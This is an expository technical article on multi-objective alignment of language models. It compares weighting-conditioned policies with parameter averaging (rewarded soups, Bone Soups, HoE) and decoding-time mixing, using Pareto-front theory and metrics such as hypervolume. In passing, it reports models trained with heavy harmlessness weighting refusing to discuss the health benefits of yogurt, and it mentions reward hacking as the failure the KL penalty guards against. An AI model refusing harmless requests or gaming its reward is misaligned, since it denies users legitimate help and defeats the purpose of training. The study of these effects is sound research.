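# Conditioning One Language Model on Reward Weightings Versus Combining Specialist Models

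## Competing objectives, weightings and the Pareto front

Multi-objective alignment means training a language model for several qualities at once when those qualities conflict. For example, a helpful answer may be harmful, and a thorough answer is rarely short. People also disagree about the right balance, so researchers want a system that lets the user choose among many balances after training. The two broad ways to build one are to train a single model that takes the desired balance as an input, or to train a specialist model for each quality and combine the specialists afterwards.

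Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, conditioned LLaMA-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, on reward weightings and asked it which animals a person can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks, elk, moose and bear and called hunting an exciting way to spend time outdoors. With all the weight on harmlessness, it apologised and declined to answer. With the weight split evenly, it gave the list again and added a reminder to check local laws and get a licence.

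Each quality that the developer wants to maximise is an objective. A weighting represents the balance the user wants between these objectives. It is a list of non-negative numbers w = (w₁, …, wₘ), one per objective, that add up to 1. The set of all possible weightings is called a simplex, which is a line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) for two objectives and a triangle for three. Papers use "weights" for both the user's list and the numbers inside the network, so here "weighting" means the list and "parameters" means the network's numbers.

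### From a score to a trained model

A policy is a language model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. It computes this probability one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reward model is a second network, usually trained on human judgements, that maps a prompt and a response to a number. Some objectives don't need a reward model, because a short program can check whether a sum is right or a response is under forty words.

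The usefulness of an objective depends on how well its scorer measures it. Lee and colleagues found that models given a heavy harmlessness weighting refused to discuss the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave such refusals high scores, while a different harmlessness scorer penalised them.

For a single objective, training maximises

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

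where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The second term is the KL penalty, a charge for drifting from the reference model π_ref, which is the model from which training starts. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over the policy's responses, of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). The number β sets the strength of the charge. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Language Policy*, describe the penalty as a guard against reward hacking, where training finds responses that score well without being good.

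This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt x, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each response y by exp(r(x, y)/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A small β concentrates probability on the highest-scoring responses, while a large β keeps the policy close to the reference model.

No one can compute that solution directly over all possible texts, so developers approximate it with one of a few standard algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses, uses a learned value function to estimate how much better each one was than expected, and shifts probability towards the better ones in steps of limited size. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) omits the value function and scores each response relative to others the model gave to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model.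 It trains on pairs of responses in which a judge preferred one, and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, measuring both against the reference model.

Most of these experiments also save memory with low-rank adapters (LoRA). The developer freezes each large matrix W₀ in the network and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *Panacea* that one such adapter for a seven-billion-parameter model has nearly 20 million parameters, under 0.3 per cent of the model's total.

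With several objectives, the usual move is to add up the rewards in the proportions of the weighting:

r_w(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₘrₘ(x, y)

This is the scalarised reward. It is a single number, so all the methods above apply to it unchanged. But if one scorer ranges over twenty points and another over one, the first almost entirely determines the scalarised reward under a weighting of (0.5, 0.5). Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, therefore standardise each reward within the group of responses to a prompt before they apply the weighting. They acknowledge that training may then no longer maximise any fixed weighted sum of the raw rewards.

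### Dominance and the front

One policy dominates another if its expected reward is at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto-optimal, and the expected rewards of all the Pareto-optimal policies make up the Pareto front. Moving along the front to raise the expected reward on one objective lowers it on at least one other.

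The definition concerns averages, and single responses can be misleading. Karouzos and Aletras asked their model about manipulation techniques in marketing. With equal weights, its response scored 5.7 for helpfulness and 5.8 for harmlessness. With all the weight on helpfulness and none on harmlessness, its response scored higher on both, at 8.0 and 7.8. Across all 1,354 test prompts, however, the model's average scores nearly always moved in the requested direction.

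A Pareto front has length only where the objectives conflict, and how much they conflict varies a lot. Lee and colleagues sampled responses from a model not optimised for either objective and checked how often the two reward models ranked two responses in the same order. For harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful prompts, the reward models agreed on about 26 per cent of pairs, far below the 50 per cent expected by chance. For the quality and faithfulness of summaries, they agreed on about 44 per cent. With a different quality scorer for summaries, even training a separate model for every weighting produced little spread in the results. A short front can therefore result from the objectives rather than the method.

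### What weighted sums can reach

Suppose policy A earns average rewards of (1, 5) and policy B earns (5, 1). A third policy could toss a coin for every prompt, responding as A on heads and as B on tails. Its average rewards would be (3, 3), halfway between the two, and a biased coin could reach any other point on the line from A to B. The same method works for any two policies, so if policies may randomise freely, the set of achievable expected rewards is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

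Convexity justifies the weighted sum. At any point on the boundary of a convex set, one can draw a straight line (or a plane, with three objectives) that touches the set there and has the whole set on one side. On the Pareto front, the tilt of that line corresponds to a weighting with no negative entries, and the point it touches has the highest scalarised reward for that weighting. Every point on the front is therefore optimal for some weighting. The argument still holds with the KL penalty, because a coin-tossing mixture of two models has a KL divergence from the reference model no greater than the average of the two models' divergences.

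Theorists know the front's shape in more detail for finite Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step choice. Text generation with a length limit is one such process, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves that the achievable returns form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and sharp corners, and that the front lies on its boundary. Each corner is the return of a deterministic policy, which always makes the same choice in the same situation. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that, with K objectives, a mixture of at most K such policies is enough to optimise any overall score that improves whenever one objective improves.

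The guarantee fails if every policy must be deterministic, which rules out the coin. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that weighted sums can then miss Pareto-optimal policies. For example, suppose there is a deterministic policy C at (2.5, 2.5) alongside A and B. Neither A nor B dominates C, but under any weighting one of them has a scalarised reward of at least 3, while C's is 2.5, so no weighted sum selects C.

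Language models can sample at random, but the argument also needs every mixture of two policies to be available as a policy. Zhong and colleagues assume that the model can represent every distribution over responses, and consider this assumption easy to satisfy. Lee and colleagues call closure under mixing an idealisation for any single parameterised model. Their view seems safer for a small adapter on a frozen network. Convexity describes what an unrestricted policy could do, and experiments are needed to find out how close a real one comes.

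Even in the ideal case, changing the weighting in equal steps may not change the results in equal steps. Take an achievable set whose front has corners at (1, 5), (3, 4) and (5, 1), and try the eleven weightings from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. The first four all select (1, 5) and the last four all select (5, 1). Only (0.4, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5) select the middle corner, and at (0.6, 0.4) it ties with (5, 1). A KL penalty rounds off the corners because it makes the optimal policy change smoothly with the weighting, but the steps in the results can stay just as uneven. Das and Dennis described this weakness of weighted sums in 1997.

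Qiu and colleagues favour replacing the weighted sum of rewards with Tchebycheff scalarisation, which picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score is smallest. They show that this gives the user's weighting better control over the outcome than the sum does. Zhong and colleagues tried both, but most language-model methods have kept the weighted sum.

### The expensive yardstick

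The most direct way to serve different weightings is to train a separate model for each one. This is per-weighting training, which many papers call MORLHF (multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback). If training fully succeeds and every objective has a positive weight, the resulting model is Pareto-optimal among the policies that the network can represent. The guarantee is slightly weaker when an objective has zero weight, because training has no reason to improve that objective even if it could do so without making the others worse.

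Training a separate model for each weighting takes a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues needed eleven runs and about 102 hours of GPU time to cover two objectives in steps of 0.1. With the same step size, there are 66 weightings for three objectives and 92,378 for ten, the most objectives that Zhong and colleagues tested. Researchers therefore use per-weighting training mostly as a baseline. A real run stops short of the true optimum, so a method that uses less compute can match or beat this baseline without passing any theoretical limit.

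Three approaches are meant to achieve nearly the same result with less computation. A conditioned policy is a single model trained to take the weighting as an input, either as words in the prompt or, in the conditional language policies of Wang and colleagues, as a setting that changes the model's parameters. Parameter averaging, best known as rewarded soups, takes a weighted average of the specialists' parameters. A decoding mixture, as in multi-objective decoding, keeps the specialists separate and combines their next-token predictions during generation.

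### Measuring coverage and responsiveness

To compare methods, researchers run each one at a series of weightings, average the scores over a test set, and summarise the resulting points. The most common summary is hypervolume, the area (or volume, with more than two objectives) of score combinations that a method's results match or beat, measured from a fixed reference point.

Suppose a model produces the three points (1, 5), (3, 4) and (5, 1), and the reference point is the origin. The covered area is 5 high between 0 and 1 on the first objective, 4 high from 1 to 3, and 1 high from 3 to 5, so the hypervolume is 5 + 8 + 2 = 15. Suppose a second model produces (4, 4) for every weighting. Its hypervolume is 4 × 4 = 16. The second model has the larger hypervolume, although a user who cares only about the first objective can get a 5 from the first model but only a 4 from the second.

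Other measures capture what hypervolume misses. Span is the difference between the highest and lowest average score on an objective as the weighting varies. A reversal is a step at which the weighting on an objective goes up and its average score goes down. Average scalarised return is the sum of the model's scores at each weighting, weighted by that same weighting, then averaged over all the weightings. Lee and colleagues call it the inner product, and Karouzos and Aletras call it alignment. The table applies all of these measures to the two models above and to a third, which produces the first model's points in the wrong order, so that the user who asked for the second objective gets (5, 1). Each model is evaluated at the weightings (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0).

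| Imaginary model | Hypervolume | Span on each objective | Reversals on each objective | Average scalarised return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the weighting | 15 | 4 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Always delivers (4, 4) | 16 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Follows it backwards | 15 | 4 | 2 | 1.8 |

Neither hypervolume nor span distinguishes the first model from the third. Hypervolume ignores which weighting produced which point. Counting reversals reveals the problem with the third model but not with the second, which has no reversals. Average scalarised return ranks the models correctly here, but it combines quality with how closely a model follows the weighting, so a strong enough model that ignored the weighting would also rank first.

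Hypervolumes from different papers are also not comparable, because papers use different reference points. Karouzos and Aletras put helpfulness and harmlessness on a fixed scale and measure from zero. Lee and colleagues set the reference point a little below the worst score of any method in their comparison, so including one method with very low scores can raise every method's hypervolume.

The (4, 4) problem occurs in real measurements. On a nine-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family, Karouzos and Aletras tested a policy that has no weighting input and therefore a span of zero. Its hypervolume for helpfulness and harmlessness was 0.732, higher than three of the four conditioned baselines, which scored between 0.691 and 0.710. They also trained a version of their own method with the weighting held fixed during training. It reached 0.820, higher than every baseline, yet its average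 helpfulness changed by only 0.12 points across the range of weightings, compared with 1.93 for the full method. A comparison has to report coverage and responsiveness separately, because a method can do very well on one and poorly on the other. Wang and colleagues describe the two as pushing the front out and stretching it out.

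## Averaging the parameters of specialist models

Parameter averaging lets users choose among trade-offs without a separate training run for each one, and the averaged model is a single network that takes no more compute to run than one specialist. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *Rewarded soups* for models trained by reinforcement learning on different rewards. They took the name from "model soups", an earlier technique that averages models trained for the same task with different settings.

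Every specialist in a rewarded soup starts from the same model. In the language experiments this was LLaMA-7B after some fine-tuning on instructions. The developer makes one copy per objective and trains each copy on its own reward, leaving the algorithm and settings the same. This produces parameter vectors θ₁, …, θₘ, which are lists of equal length. For a weighting w, the soup is

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + … + wₘθₘ

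With a weighting of (0.7, 0.3), a parameter equal to 0.10 in the first specialist and 0.20 in the second becomes 0.13. The developer can use the weighting as the averaging coefficients, as here, or try many sets of coefficients and keep the soup that scores best for the user on held-out prompts. In an image-captioning experiment, Rame and colleagues found that both methods came close to the best available soup.

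Per-weighting training averages the rewards before training, while a soup averages the parameters afterwards. It isn't obvious that the two should give similar models.

### Linear mode connectivity

A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a useless one. This is partly because different arrangements of the same parameters can compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. But averaging the swapped network with the original mixes the parameters of unrelated units.

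Linear mode connectivity is the favourable case, in which performance holds up along the straight line between two parameter vectors. Rame and colleagues extend the definition to several rewards. Write R_k(θ) for the average reward on objective k of the model with parameters θ. The condition is that, for every objective k and all non-negative coefficients λ₁, …, λₘ that add up to 1,

R_k(λ₁θ₁ + … + λₘθₘ) ≥ λ₁R_k(θ₁) + … + λₘR_k(θₘ)

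Suppose two specialists score (1, 5) and (5, 1). The condition requires their equal average to score at least (3, 3), which is no better than the coin toss described earlier. A soup can meet the condition and still fall well short of a Pareto front that passes through (4, 4), so Rame and colleagues state Pareto-optimality as a separate hypothesis. They call both the condition and Pareto-optimality working hypotheses because neither has a general proof.

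The condition is plausible because the specialists share a starting point. Fine-tuning a good pre-trained model moves its parameters only a little, and over short distances a network's output changes almost linearly with its parameters. Rame and colleagues use a Taylor expansion around the soup to write each specialist's output as the soup's output, plus a term proportional to the specialist's displacement from the soup, plus a remainder. Averaging the specialists' outputs with the soup's coefficients cancels the displacement terms, so the average differs from the soup's output only by a remainder that grows with the square of the distance between the specialists. Averaging parameters therefore approximates averaging predictions with less compute, but doubling the distance roughly quadruples the error.

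This is why it is a problem when the specialists' weights drift apart. Linear mode connectivity fails in the extreme case of networks trained from scratch. Longer fine-tuning could in principle cause the same failure, so Rame and colleagues tested twice as many training steps for news summaries and image captions, and found that the soups still gave good Pareto fronts.

Conflict between the rewards seems to harm averaging more. In the captioning experiments, training on METEOR, a metric that gives credit for synonyms, made the other metrics worse, and training a separate model for each weighting beat soups that included the METEOR specialist. Image generation results also got worse when one reward was inversely correlated with image quality. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that soups will probably do less well when rewards are fully opposed. This limitation matters because users most need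 a choice when objectives conflict. The three-response example in the next section shows that averaging can fail even in a tiny model.

### When the average is close to optimal

Rame and colleagues also work out how good a soup can be when each reward is a quadratic function of the parameters. This is a reasonable approximation when the specialists stay close together. In the simplest version,

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i‖θ − θ_i‖²

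Each reward is highest at its specialist's parameters and falls off equally in every direction, with steepness η_i. Setting the derivative of the scalarised reward to zero shows that the best parameters for a weighting w are an average of the specialists' parameters, with coefficients proportional to w_iη_i. Every optimal model is therefore a soup, but the coefficients equal the weighting only if the rewards are equally steep. If the second reward is four times as steep as the first, a user who wants to weight them equally needs coefficients of 0.2 and 0.8.

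Round hills are too simple, because a reward can be sensitive to one parameter and indifferent to another. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with two parameters, x and y:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The specialists are at (1, 1) and (3, −1). For equal weights, the best point is (2, −0.6), with a scalarised reward of −2.6. The equal average of the specialists is (2, 0), which scores −3.5. The best soup weights the first specialist by about 0.29 and the second by about 0.71, and scores about −2.86. No soup can reach −2.6, because x would need an even average while y would need coefficients of 0.2 and 0.8, and a soup has one set of coefficients for the whole network.

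Rame and colleagues bound the loss from this restriction for two objectives. The bound depends on M, the largest ratio between the two rewards' steepness in any single parameter. Suppose each specialist scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other, and the user weights the objectives equally. The coin toss then gives a scalarised reward of 0.5, and the soup gives 0.75. If M is 1, no model can beat the soup. If M is 2, no model can score above 0.78, so the soup is still nearly optimal. If M is 10, the limit rises to 0.92, and it approaches 1 as M grows further. M is likely to be larger for more dissimilar rewards, so the guarantee weakens in the same cases where the specialists drift apart.

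These papers don't measure M for any real pair of objectives, and the analysis assumes that each specialist fully maximizes its own reward. The analysis is still useful because it distinguishes two faults, using the wrong coefficients and using the same coefficients for every part of the network. Later methods try to fix one or the other.

### Averaging adapters

Many of the specialists in this literature are low-rank adapters, which raises a practical question about what to average. Since the coefficients add up to 1, averaging the complete matrices W₀ + BA of two specialists gives

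W₀ + w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂

The frozen part stays as it was and the products BA are averaged. A developer who has B and A in separate files might average those instead, which gives

W₀ + (w₁B₁ + w₂B₂)(w₁A₁ + w₂A₂)

This is a different matrix. Multiplying out the brackets produces the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which pair one specialist's B with the other's A and were not used in training. The first expression minus the second is w₁w₂(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂). This difference is zero if the specialists have the same A or the same B, and small if either pair is close.

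Averaging the factors separately can also erase the training entirely. Flipping the sign of every number in both B and A leaves BA unchanged, so an adapter and its sign-flipped copy produce specialists that behave identically. Any sensible average of the two should behave the same way, but the equal average of their factors is zero.

Averaging the products avoids this, but the sum of two rank-r products can have rank 2r, so the result may not fit into an adapter of the original size. The developer can add the sum to W₀ or keep both adapters and add their outputs, as Li, Du and colleagues (2025) do in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*.

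### The original language experiments

Rame and colleagues trained LoRA specialists with PPO on five kinds of text. The most informative tests involved summarizing Reuters news and Reddit posts, where one reward model scored completeness and the other scored faithfulness to the source. The outputs were only 16 to 32 tokens long.

On both datasets the soups scored above the straight line between the two specialists, as linear mode connectivity requires, and their front had much the same shape as the one from per-weighting training. The hypervolumes in this paper measure the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better, the reverse of the usual convention. The soups were slightly worse than per-weighting training on Reuters (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly better on Reddit (1.176 against 1.186). Rame and colleagues suspect that averaging also smooths out some of the noise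 in training, which would explain how a soup can beat a model trained directly for the weighting.

One example is a news story about vigilantes in Malawi hunting suspected vampires. The completeness specialist's summary mentioned the killings, the United Nations, the American embassy and the no-go zones. The faithfulness specialist's summary said only that vigilante violence had caused widespread panic and death. Between these two, the soups' summaries mostly lost details as the coefficient on faithfulness rose, but stayed grammatical. The summaries' perplexity, which measures how poorly a separate language model predicts their text, also changed gradually between the specialists' values.

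The remaining tasks were technical questions from Stack Exchange, film reviews and assistant conversations. The reward models for these tasks all scored whether a response was adequate and differed mainly in their architecture and training. Averaging worked, including an equal average of four assistant specialists, but rewards that measure nearly the same thing are an easy test. These 2023 experiments provide little evidence about strongly conflicting objectives or long responses.

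### Personalized soups and a prompted rival

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, compared averaging with a single model trained for all the objectives at once. Their objectives were opposing preferences on three dimensions:

| Dimension | One preference | Its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | An elementary school pupil can follow it | Only a PhD student in the field can follow it |
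| Informativeness | Concise and to the point | Very informative, with full background |
| Style | Friendly, witty and humorous | Unfriendly |

A simulated user chose one preference from each row, which gives eight combinations. The weighting was all or nothing, so a user could ask for a concise answer or a thorough one but not one 70 per cent of the way between them. The experiment therefore tests whether a method can combine preferences but provides little evidence of how well it covers a Pareto front.

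Jang and colleagues started from Tulu-7B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B. They used a larger Tulu model to generate pairs of responses to 10,000 prompts, and GPT-4 to judge which response in each pair better fitted a given preference. They trained a reward model on these judgements, with the preference as part of its input, and then used PPO to train a specialist for each of the six preferences. For each user, they averaged the parameters of the three specialists for the preferences the user had chosen.

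The comparison method, Prompted-MORL, was a single policy that received all three preferences as sentences in its prompt. During training, its reward for each response was the average of three scores from the reward model, one for each preference. This policy was trained on all eight combinations of preferences, while the specialists were trained on none of them.

Jang and colleagues ran 50 open-ended prompts with each of the eight preference combinations. A judge compared two responses separately on each of the three preferences, and the method that won on more of them won the comparison. The win rates exclude ties. Against the prompted policy, the soup won 53.04 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4 as judge, but 43.79 per cent with 24 crowdworkers as judges. Averaged over all five opponents, including ordinary RLHF and untrained prompting, the soup's win rate was 55.2 per cent with GPT-4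 and 55.3 per cent with the crowdworkers. The prompted policy's average was 52.5 per cent with GPT-4 and 58.7 per cent with the crowdworkers.

The human result deserves more weight because GPT-4 had supplied the training labels, so its judgments were partly an evaluation of its own labels. The GPT-4 result was also close to a tie. Even if all 400 comparisons had been independent and none tied, the standard error would have been about 2.5 percentage points. Another reason for caution about all of these figures is that Jang and colleagues used the same 50 evaluation prompts to decide which training checkpoint of each model to keep.

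The soup's advantage was clearer when they added two more styles, sassy and sarcastic. They retrained the prompted policy on all sixteen combinations, but had to train only two new specialists for the soup. GPT-4 preferred the soup in 59.06 per cent of decided comparisons across the sixteen combinations. So a developer who expects to keep adding preferences has a reason to use specialists, even if a jointly trained model is better on a fixed list.

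### Training specialists on mixtures

In one captioning experiment, Rame and colleagues improved the Pareto front by also averaging in a model trained on an equal mixture of both rewards. They suggested that an intermediate model helps when two specialists are too far apart to average well. Xie and colleagues' method, Bone Soups, trains every specialist on a mixture of rewards.

With two objectives, one specialist maximises βr₁ + (1 − β)r₂ and the other maximises (1 − β)r₁ + βr₂, where β lies between 0.5 and 1. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) Setting β to 1 gives ordinary rewarded soups. In the two-parameter example above, β = 0.6 puts the specialists at about (2.2, −0.71) and (1.8, −0.45). Their equal average, (2, −0.58), scores −2.601, compared with −2.6 for the optimum and −2.86 for the best ordinary soup.

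Because no specialist represents a pure objective any more, the user's weighting can't serve directly as the averaging coefficients. Xie and colleagues choose coefficients for which the specialists' training mixtures add up to the weighting requested. If T is the matrix whose columns are those mixtures, this means solving Tλ = w, so λ = T⁻¹w. For two objectives the solution is

λ₁ = (β + w₁ − 1) / (2β − 1), and λ₂ = 1 − λ₁

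Take specialists trained at (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). A request for (0.5, 0.5) gives equal coefficients, and a request for (0.7, 0.3) simply returns the first specialist. For (0.9, 0.1), the formula gives λ₁ = 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 and λ₂ = −0.5. The mixtures do add up as they should:

1.5 × (0.7, 0.3) − 0.5 × (0.3, 0.7) = (0.9, 0.1)

A negative coefficient means extrapolation. The resulting model lies on the line through the two specialists but beyond the first one, at a distance of half the gap between them. Any request that gives an objective more than 0.7 or less than 0.3 falls outside the segment between the specialists. Extreme requests fall further outside it when the training mixtures are closer together. With β = 0.6, for example, a request for (1, 0) needs coefficients of 3 and −2. Linear mode connectivity covers only non-negative coefficients, so it gives no guarantee about such models.

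Xie and colleagues prove a theorem about Bone Soups, but it establishes less than they claim. It assumes that the rewards are round quadratic hills of different steepness, and it guarantees that Bone Soups beats rewarded soups over a middle range of weightings. For β = 0.7 that range runs from about 0.12 to 0.88, so (0.9, 0.1) lies just outside. The error formulas in their proof imply that Bone Soups comes closer to the optimum at that weighting only if one hill is more than about 3.3 times as steep as the other. The theorem also compares Bone Soups only with soups whose coefficients equal the weighting, and Rame and colleagues had already shown that soups with the right coefficients are optimal under the same assumptions. The theorem therefore shows that Bone Soups usually comes closer to the optimum for the requested weighting, but not that it produces a better Pareto front. The two-parameter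 example is stronger evidence of a better front, because its second reward is steeper in one direction than in the other.

The experiments compare the methods on six pairs of objectives. The first three pairs in the table below use LLaMA-2-7B, and the other three use T5-large, a smaller and older model, on questions that need long answers. Higher scores are better throughout, and the inner product is the average scalarised return defined earlier.

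| Objectives | Hypervolume, rewarded soups | Hypervolume, Bone Soups | Inner product, rewarded soups | Inner product, Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.24 | 1.70 | 2.11 |
| Helpfulness and humour | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1.89 | 2.06 |
| Faithfulness and preferred summaries | 0.61 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.89 |
| Factuality and relevance | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Completeness and relevance | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
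| Factuality and completeness | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Bone Soups beat rewarded soups on both measures for every pair. But rewarded soups did slightly better on the paper's controllability score, which measures how reliably a model follows the weighting, for completeness and relevance (1.00 against 0.98) and for factuality and completeness (0.98 against 0.93). Bone Soups gained the most on faithfulness and preferred summaries, though Rewards-in-Context, a model that reads the weighting in its prompt, had an even higher hypervolume on that pair, at 1.23. However, only six of the eleven Rewards-in-Context points lay on its front, and it did far worse than both soups on the two pairs that involve helpfulness.

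One possible explanation for the gain is that PPO is steadier with a mixed reward, as Xie and colleagues found. Training on factuality alone drove up the KL divergence and triggered an early stop, and some mixed-reward runs ended with higher factuality than the factuality-only run. This contradicts the assumption that a single-objective specialist maximizes its own reward. It also helps to explain why extrapolation works at the extremes, where ordinary specialists should in theory do best.

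The coefficients matter too. When Xie and colleagues used the same mixed-reward specialists but set the coefficients equal to the weighting, the results were worse than rewarded soups for factuality and completeness, and worse than the full method on all three question-answering pairs. The exact mixtures seem to matter less. Xie and colleagues tried eight other training matrices, and rewarded soups ranked below all the mixed-reward variants on each of those pairs.

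After averaging, Xie and colleagues move the merged model further from its starting point, by between 10 and 50 per cent of the distance it has already moved. They report that this extra step improves the front for helpfulness and harmlessness, so the mixed training may not account for all of the gain there. Their scores come from reward models and GPT-4, without human judges.

### Routing among adapters

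Bone Soups still applies one set of coefficients to the whole network. HoE (Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts), by Li and colleagues, lets the coefficients vary between layers and with the text. It starts from existing single-objective models and has three stages.

To build the adapters, Li and colleagues subtract the base model's parameters from each specialist's and compress the difference into low-rank factors by keeping the largest components of its singular value decomposition. This requires no training, but it loses information if the rank is too small. For a mathematics specialist, performance dropped noticeably at ranks below 128. They also create adapters for intermediate weightings, such as (0.5, 0.5), using merging methods that strengthen parameter changes useful to all the objectives and suppress conflicting ones, instead of taking a plain average.

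The second stage uses PPO to train one small router for each weighting, while the adapters stay frozen. A router consists of a single linear layer at every place where the adapters act. Each layer reads the hidden state and gives each adapter at that place a score, which determines how much the adapter contributes. Li and colleagues use Tchebycheff scalarisation because they found that a weighted sum often pushed the policy towards the ends of the front and made training unstable.

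When a user supplies a weighting, the last stage finds the nearest weightings that have an expert and writes the request as a combination of them. For instance, with experts at (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), a request for (0.8, 0.2) becomes 0.6 of the first and 0.4 of the second. The last stage then combines the corresponding routers' outputs in those proportions to determine how to mix the adapters.

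In an ablation that started with two single-objective adapters, Li and colleagues found that adding one adapter for an intermediate weighting expanded the front considerably, but only near that weighting. Adding one router gave a modest gain. Adding both an adapter and a router covered nearly the whole front, and adding two adapters came close to per-weighting training.

In seven two-objective tests, HoE's Pareto front lay beyond that of rewarded soups at every weighting, even when Li and colleagues removed the routers. HoE also outperformed Rewards-in-Context in five of the seven tests. Rewards-in-Context was slightly ahead at some weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness, which Li and colleagues attribute to its online training handling strong conflict between objectives better.

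They also tested five objectives from HelpSteer, a dataset that rates responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. With equal weights, HoE averaged 62.1 across the five and rewarded soups averaged 58.2. Li and colleagues then raised the weights on complexity and verbosity from 0.2 to 0.33 each and lowered the others to 0.11. HoE's complexity score rose by 0.4 points and its verbosity score by 1.8. The same scores rose by 3.2 and 2.4 for rewarded soups, and by 2.9 and 6.1 for Rewards-in-Context. HoE still beat rewarded soups on every objective at both weightings, but it responded least to the new weights.

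## Mixing specialists' predictions during decoding

A developer who has one specialist per objective can combine the specialists' outputs without changing their parameters. At each step, every specialist assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the decoder merges these predictions before it chooses a token. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) call their version of this multi-objective decoding (MOD) in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. The specialists can differ in size and architecture, as long as they share a tokenizer (the scheme that splits text into tokens). The drawback is that every specialist has to run for every token.

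Rewarded soups rely on a hypothesis about interpolating between two sets of parameters, while MOD starts from an exact result that the method used in practice only approximates.

### The exact mixture

By the exact solution given earlier for a single reward, the optimal specialist for objective i is

π_i(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r_i(x, y)/β ) / Z_i(x)

where Z_i(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the specialist:

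r_i(x, y) = β log[ π_i(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z_i(x)

So anyone who has an optimal specialist and its reference model can recover the reward of every response, up to a constant for each prompt. For a weighting w, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · exp( (w₁r₁ + … + wₘrₘ)/β ). Substituting the recovered rewards gives

π_w(y | x) ∝ π_ref · (π₁/π_ref)^w₁ · … · (πₘ/π_ref)^wₘ = π₁^w₁ · … · πₘ^wₘ

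Rescaling the probabilities removes the constants Z_i, because they are the same for every response. The reference model cancels because the weights add up to 1. The best policy for any weighting is therefore the product of the specialists' probabilities, each raised to its weight, and computing it requires no reward model or further training.

This product is a weighted geometric mean of the specialists' probabilities, while the coin toss between policies described earlier gives an ordinary average. Suppose one specialist gives response A a probability of 40 per cent and the other gives it 0.01 per cent, while both give response B 10 per cent. A fair coin toss between the specialists produces A twice as often as B. With equal weights, the geometric mean is about 0.6 per cent for A and 10 per cent for B (before rescaling), so the mixture produces B far more often. A response is likely under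 the mixture only if it is reasonably likely under every specialist with a substantial weight. This favours compromise responses, which is how a mixture can beat the straight line between two specialists.

The derivation assumes that all the specialists share the same reference model and the same β. If specialist i used its own β_i, the exponent would become w_iβ_i/β and the reference model would usually no longer cancel. Shi and colleagues also extend the result to other penalties. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence, for example, changes the combination rule to a weighted harmonic mean.

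### From whole responses to single tokens

The formula applies to complete responses, and a language model generates one token at a time. The exact mixture's probability for a next token s is proportional to

π₁(s | x, y_<t)^w₁ · … · πₘ(s | x, y_<t)^wₘ · F(y_<t, s)

where y_<t is the text so far. To get F, take every possible way of finishing the response after s, mix the specialists' probabilities for that ending in the same way, and add up the results. F equals 1 if the specialists agree completely about what comes next, and it shrinks towards 0 as they disagree. Computing it would mean looking at every possible ending. Token-by-token mixing simply leaves it out, so it overrates openings that lead to a disagreement.

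Sampling token by token can give a reply a very different probability from the exact mixture. Suppose two specialists write two-word replies, and both begin with "Definitely" 55 per cent of the time and "It" 45 per cent of the time. After "It", both always continue with "depends". After "Definitely", one continues with "yes" 99 per cent of the time and "not" 1 per cent, and the other does the reverse. With equal weights, the exact mixture gives "It depends" a probability of about 80 per cent. Sampling token by token gives it 45 per cent, because the specialists' probabilities for the first word don't reflect their disagreement about the second.

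Instead of sampling from the exact mixture, Shi and colleagues search for the response to which the reference model assigns the highest probability among all responses whose scalarised reward reaches some threshold. They prove that the response with the highest mixed probability solves this problem for some threshold. Before rescaling, the mixed probability equals the reference model's probability times a quantity that rises with the scalarised reward, so any response with a higher reference probability and at least as much reward would have a higher mixed probability too. The guarantee is limited because the threshold is the reward of the winning response, and the user can't set it.

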